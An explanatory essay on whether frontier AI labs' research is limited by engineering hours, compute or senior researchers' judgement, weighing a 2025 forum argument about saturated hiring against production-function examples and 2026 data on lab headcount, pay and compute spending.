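# Are frontier AI labs limited by engineering time, or by compute and research taste?

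## The question and the inputs to AI research

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. People who follow these companies disagree about what limits their research. In January 2025 Thane Ruthenis argued on the online forum LessWrong that the limits are computing power and senior researchers' judgement, since rich labs short of engineers would already have hired more. Ruthenis concluded that AI coding tools could add little. Others think that engineering makes up most of the labour in AI research and that speeding it up would matter a great deal. The labs' own experience now bears on this disagreement. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase that May.

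### From an idea to a released model

A language model uses a calculation called attention to compare each word in a text with all the words before it. The computation required rises steeply as texts get longer. Suppose a researcher suspects that the model could skip most of these comparisons, an approach called sparse attention, and perform almost as well.

At this point the idea has taken some reading, a few conversations and almost no chip time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Ranking matters because ideas are plentiful. Anthropic says its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

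Researchers then have to implement the idea. For sparse attention, that means rewriting a central part of the model's code, and often the low-level programs that control how the chips do the arithmetic. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs how they spent their time, and one had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Six stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this work goes quickly. All eight described coding and debugging as slow, and as a core part of their own work even after they had become more senior. The sample is small and the interviews predate today's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), so they are a better guide to the order of the steps than to how long each takes now.

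Once the code runs, the researcher trains one small model with ordinary attention and another with sparse attention, and compares them. This takes little chip time. A poor score can mean that the idea is bad or that the code has a bug, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. One of Owen's interviewees worried about not knowing, when an agent reports that a method failed, whether to give up on the method or suspect the agent's code.

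A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the lab repeats the comparison at larger sizes. Each increase in size takes more chip time, so the lab can test fewer ideas, and whoever allocates the chips has to choose which ones. Engineers spread each run across many machines and watch for failures.

If sparse attention still looks good, it has to work with the other changes planned for the next model. Two changes that each help on their own can clash, for instance when one needs the model's data laid out in memory in a way that rules out the other. Resolving these conflicts takes more test runs and the time of people who know the whole system. The final training run, which produces the model released to the public, starts only after that. It occupies a great many chips for a long time, and Chan and colleagues note that the staff who monitor it rely on rules of thumb and on-the-fly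 interventions. What they learn from the run informs the next round of ideas.

### Who does the work

Job titles vary, but labs tend to have three kinds of technical staff. Researchers propose ideas, choose experiments and interpret the results. Research engineers turn the ideas into working experiments and often help design them. Other engineers build and maintain shared infrastructure, such as the training code, the data pipelines and the software that allocates chips.

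The boundaries are loose, since Owen's researchers spent time debugging. Anthropic instead distinguishes engineering from research by activity. It defines engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Tasks in both also vary with seniority. A new employee at Anthropic might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what a team should build next quarter.

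Here, "engineer hours" means time anyone spends writing, debugging and running the code and infrastructure for research and training. A researcher who loses an afternoon to a crashed job has spent engineer hours. They are hard to measure from outside a lab, since counting staff, or even just staff with "engineer" in their title, doesn't measure them. "Research taste" means skill at choosing which problems and experiments deserve the compute and at judging which results to trust.

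### What the chips do

Compute means chip time, and a lab uses it in three ways. Experiment compute goes to trial runs that test ideas, like the sparse-attention comparisons. Training compute goes to the final run of a model meant for release. Inference compute runs a finished model, either for customers or inside the lab, where the model may write code or carry out experiments. Labs can largely move chips between these uses, so serving customers leaves less chip time for experiments.

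Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

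Final training runs account for less than half of the research share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Measuring by spending probably overstates the experiments' share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run.

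Inference inside the lab is the hardest use of compute to observe. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote that figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but they found no public data on how much any lab spends on such inference. They assume its share of spending is still low compared with salaries and experiments. A 100-fold rise would fit that assumption if it started from a very small base.

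### How inputs combine

Economists describe arrangements like this with a production function, a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For a bakery, the inputs are bakers' hours, ovens and flour, and the output is loaves.

Suppose two bakers with one oven make 180 loaves in a morning, and a third baker raises that to 200 by keeping the oven full all morning. An input's marginal value is the output added by one more unit of it, so the third baker's marginal value is 20 loaves. A fourth baker might add five, by packing the oven more tightly and burning less bread. A second oven might now add a hundred. Bakers and ovens are complements, because each is worth more when there is more of the other. Hand-kneading bakers and a kneading machine are substitutes, because the bakery can use one in place of the other.

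Most pairs of inputs fall between perfect substitutes and perfect complements, and the elasticity of substitution measures where. Economists call two inputs substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four labs, and the two inputs were substitutes in one model and complements in the other.

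The fourth baker increased the bread output a little even though the oven was the main constraint, so "bottleneck" is a misleading word if it suggests that only one input can matter at a time. An input binds to the extent that more of it would speed things up, and several can bind at once, to different degrees. Saying that a lab "is limited by compute" means that extra chips would help a lot. Extra engineers might also help somewhat, or they might hardly help at all.

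Marginal value also depends on how much of the input is already there, so the loss from cutting an input is poor evidence of the gain from adding more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that a much larger automated workforce could bring large speedups, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. The slowdown is very likely real, and it shows that researchers matter, but it doesn't show how much more researchers would add. The bakery would lose most of its bread if two of its three bakers left, yet hiring two more would bring only a handful of extra loaves.

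A firm's spending gives outsiders a rough estimate of the marginal value of its inputs. A firm that uses its money well keeps shifting it between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same return. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more of an input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an earlier estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same share held for research as a whole, one percent more labour would raise research effort by about a third of a percent. The rule applies only to small changes, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of ten times the labour. It also assumes that managers have judged the returns correctly.

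Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct approach, a survey asking managers at the labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice of both. If the managers expected 10% more progress from the extra researchers and 60% more from the extra compute, compute would limit progress more than labour, though labour would still limit it a little. If doubling either one alone did almost nothing but doubling both did a great deal, the inputs would be strong complements. The answers would only be informed guesses, and the survey is meant as a cheaper substitute for experiments that randomly vary teams' labour and compute. To address the dispute about engineers, it would also need to ask about twice the engineers with the same researchers and compute.

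### Experiments, labour and progress

Ruthenis's argument involves how many experiments a lab can run, how much research labour it has, and how fast its AI improves. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

The number of experiments a lab can run depends on how many chips it has and how well it uses them. Denain and Wu list some sources of waste in research work, including waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. An engineer who reduces that waste gets more experiments out of the same hardware, so a lab can still have a use for engineers when every chip is booked around the clock.

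The labour input is the total effective work that goes into research, from writing code to choosing a direction. What limits it depends on the mix of tasks. One of Owen's interviewees guessed that an AI able to carry out well-specified experiments, such as one on sparse attention, would automate 60% of their working time. If so, the other 40% would still need a person, who could do at most two and a half times as much work as before, however fast the AI became. This assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same and that there are enough chips for the extra experiments. Labour could be limited by engineer hours or by taste, and the number of chips does not determine which.

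Labour affects the pace of AI progress even less directly, because it acts only through better methods, and progress also depends on compute and data. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, research produces algorithmic progress, which lets a lab reach the same capability with less compute. Among the estimates they collect, methods improve about threefold a year, and the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That is about 1.6 doublings a year from methods and 2.2 from compute. If research labour made methods improve twice as fast, the total would rise from about 3.8 doublings a year to 5.3, or roughly 40%. The estimates vary widely, though. Another that they cite puts the improvement in methods at tenfold a year, in which case methods would account for more than half of the total.

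Doubling labour also does not make methods improve twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year while the efficiency of methods has also roughly tripled every year, so a steady pace of improvement has required ever more input. If this pattern holds, a one-time increase in labour with no further growth would produce a burst of progress that then fades, unless the better AI itself kept adding to the labour.

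An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development until years of progress fit into months. In their paper on the subject, Chan and colleagues name four obstacles to turning more research labour into faster progress. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some processes take time, above all training runs, which can last three months or more. Labs can shorten the wait by training more efficiently, or avoid part of it by improving a model they have already trained, but the paper leaves open how much either method can help.

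## The argument that labs would already have hired more engineers

Ruthenis made his argument in a comment thread on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a January 2025 essay by the veteran software engineer Steve Newman about how to tell whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. Newman defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, and he described a slow path and a fast path towards it. On the slow path, the labs use AI wherever they can, but it helps only with self-contained problems, so the people looking for breakthroughs work only about twice as fast. On the fast path, AI does most of the work of designing, running and evaluating experiments.

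Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied with a hypothetical in which AI could do the vast majority of a research engineer's job and OpenAI's researchers became as productive as if they all worked ten times faster. He gave this a 20% chance by January 2027. Newman answered that a tenfold gain would mean automating at least 90% of what the researchers do, including work that depends on taste and unwritten knowledge, which would take something close to AGI.

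Greenblatt disagreed. He thought it could be enough for AI to do fairly mundane tasks extremely fast and cheaply, such as writing software, checking experiments before launch, monitoring them and debugging them. He suggested imagining junior hires who cost almost nothing and work around the clock at ten times human speed.

Ruthenis was answering that picture of a large, fast and nearly free engineering staff. Much of his comment concerned other limits. He thought that the labs' chips were already busy around the clock, that AI workers would take chip time away from experiments, and that small experiments often mislead. He offered the hiring argument as a separate line of reasoning. It runs roughly as follows:

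1. Frontier labs have vast amounts of money.
2. Money buys competent engineers, so a lab that is short of engineer hours can keep hiring until it no longer is.
3. Coding tools built on language models already speed up routine programming, so the labs' existing engineers get through simple tasks very quickly.
4. Academic researchers and open-source developers try out many more ideas, and the labs can use whatever they publish.
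5. The labs have therefore already met any valuable need for engineering, and the market for mid-level engineers and researchers is saturated.
6. More engineering, including engineering done by AI, will therefore add little.

Ruthenis allowed that AI short of AGI might double the speed of AI research, but not multiply it by ten. He based that estimate on all his points together, including the hiring argument.

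This argument is appealing because outsiders can make it without knowing what an extra engineer would contribute. They can see that the labs are rich, so if the labs wanted more engineers and money could attract them, the labs would presumably have hired them already.

Some of the premises are weaker than others. The second depends on who is available to hire, and at what pay. Greenblatt doubted that the coding tools of early 2025 were as useful as the third requires. The fourth holds for published ideas but not for much of the engineering inside a lab, since a graduate student can't fix a crash in a training system that only the lab's staff can see. Even if all four are true and every lab has hired exactly as many engineers as it should, the sixth statement doesn't follow.

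### Three meanings of "saturated"

In the bakery with one oven, a third baker adds 20 loaves a morning and a fourth would add five. If a baker's wage is worth 15 loaves, the owner employs three. The bakery then has no vacancies, even if the owner has plenty of money in the bank. If the wage fell to the value of three loaves, the owner would hire the fourth baker and sell more bread.

People who call a labour market saturated can mean at least three things:

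- There is no unfilled demand at the going wage. Every lab that wants another engineer at today's pay has already found one.
- The marginal value of an engineer equals the cost. The last engineer hired adds just enough to justify the expense.
- The marginal value of an engineer is near zero. Another engineer would add almost nothing, even for free.

Ruthenis's premises support the claim about unfilled demand and, if managers judge well, the claim that an engineer's marginal value equals their cost. His conclusion that engineers who cost almost nothing would be of almost no use follows only if that marginal value is near zero.

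Good hiring decisions are some evidence against the idea that another engineer would add almost no value. Suppose an engineer costs a lab $1 million a year. A lab that hires well keeps hiring until the next engineer would add less than $1 million, so the last one it hired adds at least about that much. The next might add $900,000. The lab would be right to turn that person away at $1 million, but also right to hire many such people at $100,000 each. The more labs pay, the further they are likely to be from the point where engineers have nothing useful left to do.

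Besides a salary, an engineer needs chips and the time of senior staff, who have to explain the work and check it. Newman said in the thread that he had often found junior developers more trouble to manage than the job was worth, and that he doubted he had ever been the sole technical lead of a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone. If supervision is the main reason the labs don't hire more engineers, then free AI engineers that need just as much supervision would have little advantage over human ones.

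The same ambiguity came up again later in the thread. Another participant expected large advances from neglected ideas in neuroscience and computer science, which AI researchers could search through and test in small experiments. Ruthenis replied that this work needs a senior researcher's taste, and that if juniors could do it, the labs could already have hired juniors. He may well be right about taste, but his point about juniors shows only that such a search isn't worth the expense of hiring them and the time needed to manage them.

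### What happens when engineering gets cheaper

How much a lab gains from cheaper engineering depends on how easily it can substitute engineers for chips. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be.

Let K be a lab's compute, fixed at 1, and L the engineering labour it hires. Each unit of research output is worth 1 to the lab, however much it already has. A unit of labour initially costs 0.5. The lab hires until one more unit of labour would add less value than it costs.

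In a flexible lab, output is √(KL). With K at 1, output is √L and the marginal value of labour is 1/(2√L). This equals the wage of 0.5 when L is 1, so the lab hires one unit of labour and produces one unit of research. If the wage falls tenfold, to 0.05, the lab hires until marginal value equals the new wage, which raises its labour from 1 to 100 and its output from 1 to 10.

In the cramped lab, engineers run short of chips sooner. Its output is 2KL/(K + L), which is 2L/(1 + L) when K is 1, and the marginal value of labour is 2/(1 + L)². At a wage of 0.5, this lab also hires one unit of labour and produces one unit of research. When the wage falls to 0.05, (1 + L)² must equal 40, so labour rises to about 5.3 and output to about 1.7. Even if engineers were free, output would stay below 2, because L/(1 + L) approaches 1 but never reaches it.

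A rigid lab fits Ruthenis's conclusion best. Each unit of chips is used with exactly one unit of labour, so output equals the smaller of K and L. This lab hires one unit of labour whether the wage is 0.5 or 0.05, and its output stays at 1.

| Lab | Labour and output at a wage of 0.5 | Labour at a wage of 0.05 | Output at a wage of 0.05 | Spending on labour at a wage of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
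| Flexible | 1 and 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Cramped | 1 and 1 | about 5.3 | about 1.7 | about 0.27 |
| Rigid | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Before the wage fell, the three labs had the same chips, staff, payroll and output, and none had a vacancy it wanted to fill. An outsider with perfect records of their hiring up to that day couldn't have told them apart. Knowing the effect of a slightly larger staff wouldn't have distinguished the flexible lab from the cramped one either, because 1% more labour raises output by about half a percent in both, and their outputs differ noticeably only after a large change in staff.

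A real lab that has stopped hiring could resemble either the rigid lab or the flexible one, since both had stopped hiring. So Ruthenis's conclusion could be true, but the hiring stop isn't evidence for it.

In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 in the flexible lab, one half in the cramped lab and zero in the rigid lab. Whitfill and Wu describe one way real labs could be flexible. Researchers with more time could design and choose their experiments more carefully, and so need fewer of them. If the true elasticity were above 1, cheap labour would help even more than in the flexible lab.

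Watching how a lab responds when the price of engineering changes would be a better test than counting vacancies. If wages fell by 10%, the flexible lab would hire about 23% more labour and the cramped lab about 11% more, while the rigid lab would hire nobody. After the tenfold fall, the flexible lab's total spending on engineering rises tenfold, while the cramped lab's drops by almost half. Real labs' responses would be harder to interpret, because they keep adding chips and because AI engineering gets better as well as cheaper.

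The example values every unit of research equally, which overstates the flexible lab's gain if the tenth discovery of the year is worth less than the first. It also holds chips fixed, which understates the gain, since a lab that saved money on engineers could spend it on compute. The ceiling of 2 in the cramped lab comes from the choice of formula, so it matches Ruthenis's guess of a doubling only by coincidence.

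Spending can be misread in a similar way. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that data from human experts drives much of AI progress, citing how much the labs are willing to pay for it. Greenblatt replied that they spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on compute. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would halt without it. He was right about the total value of oil, but we can't infer the value of additional oil from that.

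### What the hiring argument does show

The argument still gives some reason to doubt that labs have a large unmet need for engineers at current salaries. Anyone who claims that a thousand more would be worth ten times what they cost needs to explain why a lab with billions of dollars hasn't hired them. The explanation might be that there aren't that many engineers to hire, that the lab can't absorb them that quickly, or that its managers are making a mistake.

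Greenblatt later took up a more careful version of the argument. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much faster a lab would progress if AI did all its research work. They reason much as Chan and colleagues do. If a lab with fewer, less talented and far slower staff would progress much more slowly with the same total compute, then a lab with many more, better and faster researchers should progress much faster.

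They acknowledge that if labs already balance their spending on staff and chips, the gain could be much smaller than the loss, as in the bakery. But they doubt this matters much, for two reasons. The compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition model, so AI research has evidently progressed with very different mixes of people and chips. And labs effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees, so there is nothing special about the staff they have now.

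The point about pay is more convincing than the historical one, and it bears directly on Ruthenis's second premise. Nobody sells engineers who think ten times as fast as a person, so we can't infer what they would be worth from the fact that no lab has bought any. One reader of the essay objected that the real limit may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has not grown along with total compute because the largest models have grown too. If so, the past decade is little evidence of what a great surplus of engineers could achieve.

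### Greenblatt's replies in the thread

Greenblatt first distinguished two claims that Ruthenis had conflated. He was claiming that AI could multiply the labour input by ten, not that AI progress would go ten times faster. He roughly estimated that better algorithms accounted for only two-fifths of the progress in language models, with another two-fifths coming from spending more on training and one-fifth from better hardware. He granted that compute might hold back the whole process, but thought this somewhat unlikely. He thought he and Ruthenis disagreed about whether the labour that matters is mostly insight or mostly engineering. Ruthenis accepted the distinction and said he should have noticed it.

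Greenblatt sided with engineering over research taste. Most people with relevant experience he had talked to thought that taste was somewhat important but fairly common, and that fast execution mattered at least as much. He also noted that AI companies seemed about as keen to hire good, fast engineers as to hire research scientists.

This evidence is second-hand and comes from people he didn't name, though it fits what Owen's interviewees said about how slow coding and debugging are. It mostly concerns how much engineering there is and how much today's engineers matter, so it doesn't settle how much more research a lab would get from far more engineering.

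Greenblatt replied that labs would be very happy to have engineers who were nearly free, ten times faster, always available and reasonably good at research engineering. A lab can also train such a worker once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. He conceded that the word "junior" had caused some confusion. He had meant someone at least as capable as a typical engineering hire at an AI company, but who didn't know much about that company. This matters for the hiring argument because such people are harder to find than the "competent-ish" engineers Ruthenis had in mind.

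He also rejected the idea that engineers would mainly run more small experiments. They can rewrite code so each experiment uses less compute, and make experiments easier to set up. Where this works, a lab becomes more like the flexible one in the example.

Greenblatt still held this general view in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He said that plentiful compute lets researchers get away with imperfect code and badly chosen settings, but that massive increases in labour would also help, especially if the labour came with excellent intuitions. If extra chips can make up for careless work, careful work should reduce the number of chips needed, at least up to a point.

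Greenblatt never thought the tenfold figure was the most likely outcome. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected AI to speed up research engineering at frontier companies by perhaps a factor of two by early 2027. Ruthenis gave a similar number, but as a limit on how much any AI short of AGI could speed up research as a whole, rather than a forecast for engineering by a particular date.

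### The decisions of senior researchers

Ruthenis accepted that the claim was about labour but argued that it was still wrong. He divided the labour in AI research into four kinds: routine software engineering, moderately difficult design and optimisation, coming up with new ideas, and high-level decisions about which ideas to back. An example of the last kind is picking the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from many alternatives and committing to it.

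According to Ruthenis, those high-level decisions depend on how quickly senior researchers can think and talk to one another, on the results of the important experiments they order, and on how many promising ideas haven't yet been tried at scale. Faster engineering can bring in results sooner, at least where chips aren't the limit. He accepted that AI short of AGI might double the productivity of a lab's human labour, but he didn't expect it to produce better ideas or take over the thinking, so the rest would still have to wait for the senior researchers.

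The same kind of limit applies to Owen's interviewee, whose remaining tasks would cap the gain from automation. If decisions take up half of a project's time and engineering can't overlap with them, even instant engineering would only double the lab's speed.

Another participant in the thread made a similar calculation for employees who spend half their time waiting for training runs. Greenblatt agreed with the arithmetic but expected people to change how they work so that they waited less. He had made a related point to Newman about two equally promising lines of research. If AI sped up one thirtyfold and was useless for the other, researchers could concentrate on the first. The overall gain might then exceed tenfold, depending on how quickly returns diminished.

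This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the mix of tasks is fixed. It is less effective against Ruthenis, because someone still has to decide which line of research to pursue, and a lab can't avoid that by doing more of something else. It might make some decisions less important, for example by testing five options instead of choosing one, but that takes chips. How much this helps depends on how much of the work consists of such decisions, and neither of them had measurements of that.

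Ruthenis's position here no longer relies on the hiring argument. The limit on how much AI can speed up a project depends on the share of the project that senior researchers' decisions take up, whether or not the lab has hired enough engineers. If that share is a twentieth, the limit is twentyfold, and a lab with no vacancies could still gain a great deal from AI.

Greenblatt suggested that their disagreement depended on two questions, and Ruthenis agreed. One was whether scaling up current methods could produce AI that does most of the labs' software engineering with very little human help. The other was whether making that engineering cheap and extremely fast would greatly increase the total labour going into AI research.

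## Whether the market for machine learning engineers is saturated

Ruthenis argued in January 2025 that rich labs had already met any valuable need for engineers. At least one lab was behaving as he described. Anthropic could have afforded to hire more people, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that it had grown from about 300 to 950 people in under a year and then deliberately slowed hiring to keep quality up. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm.

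Anthropic soon changed course. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's pre-listing registration statement. Headcount grew by about 170% in the last twelve months of that period.

OpenAI has grown on a similar scale. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that it went from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* notes that the report of this plan relied on two unnamed people and that OpenAI did not immediately comment.

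### How many of the new staff are engineers

These totals include sales, legal and support staff, so they overstate the demand for engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of OpenAI's planned hiring to Frontier, a platform for running AI agents inside other companies, which needs staff at the customer's site. Still, sales and support can't easily account for all of the growth. Even if all of Anthropic's 940 employees in 2024 did technical work and only a third of its 5,300 do now, its technical staff would have almost doubled in 21 months.

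That doesn't prove Ruthenis wrong about January 2025. Anthropic may have had all the engineers it wanted at 950 people and wanted several times as many later. Its revenue grew by about 1,200% in the year to September 2026, and growth that fast creates new work for engineers, much of it on products rather than research. But Ruthenis was predicting what extra engineering would be worth in the years ahead, and in those years the labs kept wanting more of it.

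Public counts of vacancies are scarce and less reliable. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial tracker of job boards, listed 749 open posts at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. Eight of the ten oldest listings were for engineers, and the oldest of those had been up for almost three years. One was for work on collective communication, the software that lets many chips exchange data during training. These old listings suggest that OpenAI would still hire a good engineer who applied. They don't prove that nobody suitable has applied, because a company may leave a listing up permanently and hire several people through it.

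So the market the labs hire from doesn't look saturated in 2026, if "saturated" means that they can hire all the engineers they want at the going wage. Pay is better evidence for the other two meanings, which concern what an engineer is worth.

### What the labs pay

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. With 5,300 staff, that is about $107,000 per person per month, or $1.3 million a year. The sum covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Nearly two-thirds of it is stock, which leaves about $460,000 per person per year. A typical engineer may well get less than the average, since a few very large awards would raise it.

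In another respect, the figure is probably too low, because Anthropic had not yet begun to count most of its restricted stock units as an expense. These are promises of shares that employees receive over time. IBTimes UK puts the outstanding amount at $23.7 billion, to be spread over about two years on average. That is around $4.5 million for each person on staff in September.

A company doesn't add thousands of people at such high pay if its managers think the last ones hired contribute almost nothing. The managers could be mistaken, or they could be paying partly to keep people away from competitors, in which case the pay exceeds what the work adds to research.

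It is harder to tell whether an engineer's marginal value equals their cost. A lab that nearly triples its staff in a year probably believes that the next hire would be worth more than they cost, and is probably growing about as fast as it can interview and train people. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But that figure is an average, and most of it depends on chips and on models that earlier staff built, so it doesn't show how much another engineer would add.

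Mint also reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but if Anthropic already had about as much engineering as it could use, such an increase would have been a good reason to stop hiring engineers or to let some go. The headcount figures make it unlikely that it did either on a large scale.

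The fortunes that Anthropic's staff made when its shares began trading in November 2026 are much weaker evidence. At the offer price of $83, employees held about $232 billion in equity, or roughly $44 million each, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Most of this comes from the share price rising after the company granted the equity. Options granted up to 2023 let staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents. A very junior early hire can therefore end up richer than a senior engineer who joined shortly before the listing, even if the senior engineer's work is worth far more to the company.

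The equity does affect the cost of recruiting. At the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion in paper gains, of which about $73 billion was on vested options, which they could already exercise. Anyone who left before the rest vested would normally give up their part of it. To make up for that loss, a rival may have to offer an established Anthropic engineer much more than it would pay an equally good engineer who had nothing to give up.

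### Offers to the best-known researchers

The most famous offers came from Meta, which recruited heavily from other labs in 2025. One researcher joined for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026, after a year (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The full package would have paid for an average Anthropic employee for almost 800 years, but such packages usually pay out over several years and can depend on conditions, so the researcher may have received much less.

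People move between the labs in other directions too. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's hires that year included a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI research group.

Offers of this size are good evidence that some people are extremely scarce, but not that engineering hours are, since a company wouldn't pay a billion dollars for more help debugging code. Meta was presumably paying for judgement about which methods work at large scale, knowledge of how a rival does things, or a name that would attract other recruits. The first of these is research taste, which is what Ruthenis thought the labs were short of. The pay of ordinary technical staff is better evidence about engineering, and it is also high, though far lower than these offers.

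### Too many juniors and too few experts

Elsewhere in the economy, employment of young workers has lagged in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

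Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that when the first version of the study came out in August 2025, economists at Google attributed the decline to interest rates. Companies hire less when borrowing is expensive, and they often cut junior jobs first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) answer part of this objection in a later version of their paper. They found a gap of 16% that November, after allowing for shocks to individual firms, and the result held when they left out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely. So a slump among technology companies can't be the whole explanation. Interest rates could still explain part of the gap, even after allowing for shocks to each firm, because a firm short of money might cut its junior programmers before its other junior staff. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in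 the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, but those effects begin in 2022. Interest rates had already been rising for months when ChatGPT came out in November of that year.

Whatever the cause, there can be a surplus of junior programmers while the labs are short of engineers. One reason is that each new engineer needs chips and senior staff's time on top of a salary. Suppose the chips and time cost $2 million a year. A junior whose work would add $1.5 million a year isn't worth hiring even for free, while an experienced engineer whose work would add $5 million is worth hiring at any salary up to $3 million. A lab in this position would turn away thousands of juniors while competing for a few experts.

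A milder version of this may exist in the wider market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came mainly through fewer jobs for young workers rather than lower pay. One would expect this if salary is only part of the expense of employing a new graduate, but employers are often slow to cut pay for other reasons too.

Another reason is that the value of a skilled engineer grows with the resources they work on. An engineer who made experiments 1% more efficient would save $10,000 a year at a start-up that spends $1 million a year on chips. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate the same improvement would save almost $120 million a year, and hiring many less skilled engineers would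 not produce it if they would all have missed it.

So we can infer little about the labs from the state of the general market. The United States has well over a million software developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ between 10,000 and 13,000 people in all roles, if OpenAI is between its March figure and its target. They could hire every suitable engineer they found without visibly affecting employment among young programmers. The ADP study also groups workers by their occupation's exposure to AI, and doesn't single out people who can train large models.

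A surplus of junior engineers would matter more if the labs could quickly turn promising beginners into good research engineers. Amodei's account of Anthropic's hiring suggests that this sometimes works, because he mentioned theoretical physicists who learn fast as well as senior people from top companies. The physicists are hardly typical of the graduates who can't find a job, but they show that a lab can hire people who don't already have the right experience.

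### Why a rich lab might hold back

Anthropic's restraint in late 2024 still needs explaining, as does the small size of its staff relative to its wealth. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. At the third quarter's rate, that would pay its present staff for about 19 years, though it also faces very large bills for chips.

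Ruthenis's explanation was that more engineers would add little. Apart from the difficulty of coordinating a larger team, there are at least three other explanations, and each implies a different pattern of pay, headcount and vacancies.

| Explanation | Pay | Headcount | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More engineers would add little | Flat or falling for ordinary engineers | Flat, however much money the lab has | Few |
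| Secrecy and security | High, so that people with secrets stay | Small in sensitive teams, free to grow elsewhere | Few in sensitive teams, and slow to fill |
| Good engineers are hard to find or recognise | High, especially for people with a track record | Grows more slowly than the lab would like | Many, some open for years |
| Every hire needs chips | High, since a weak hire wastes chips | Rises as new chips arrive | Few, until more chips arrive |

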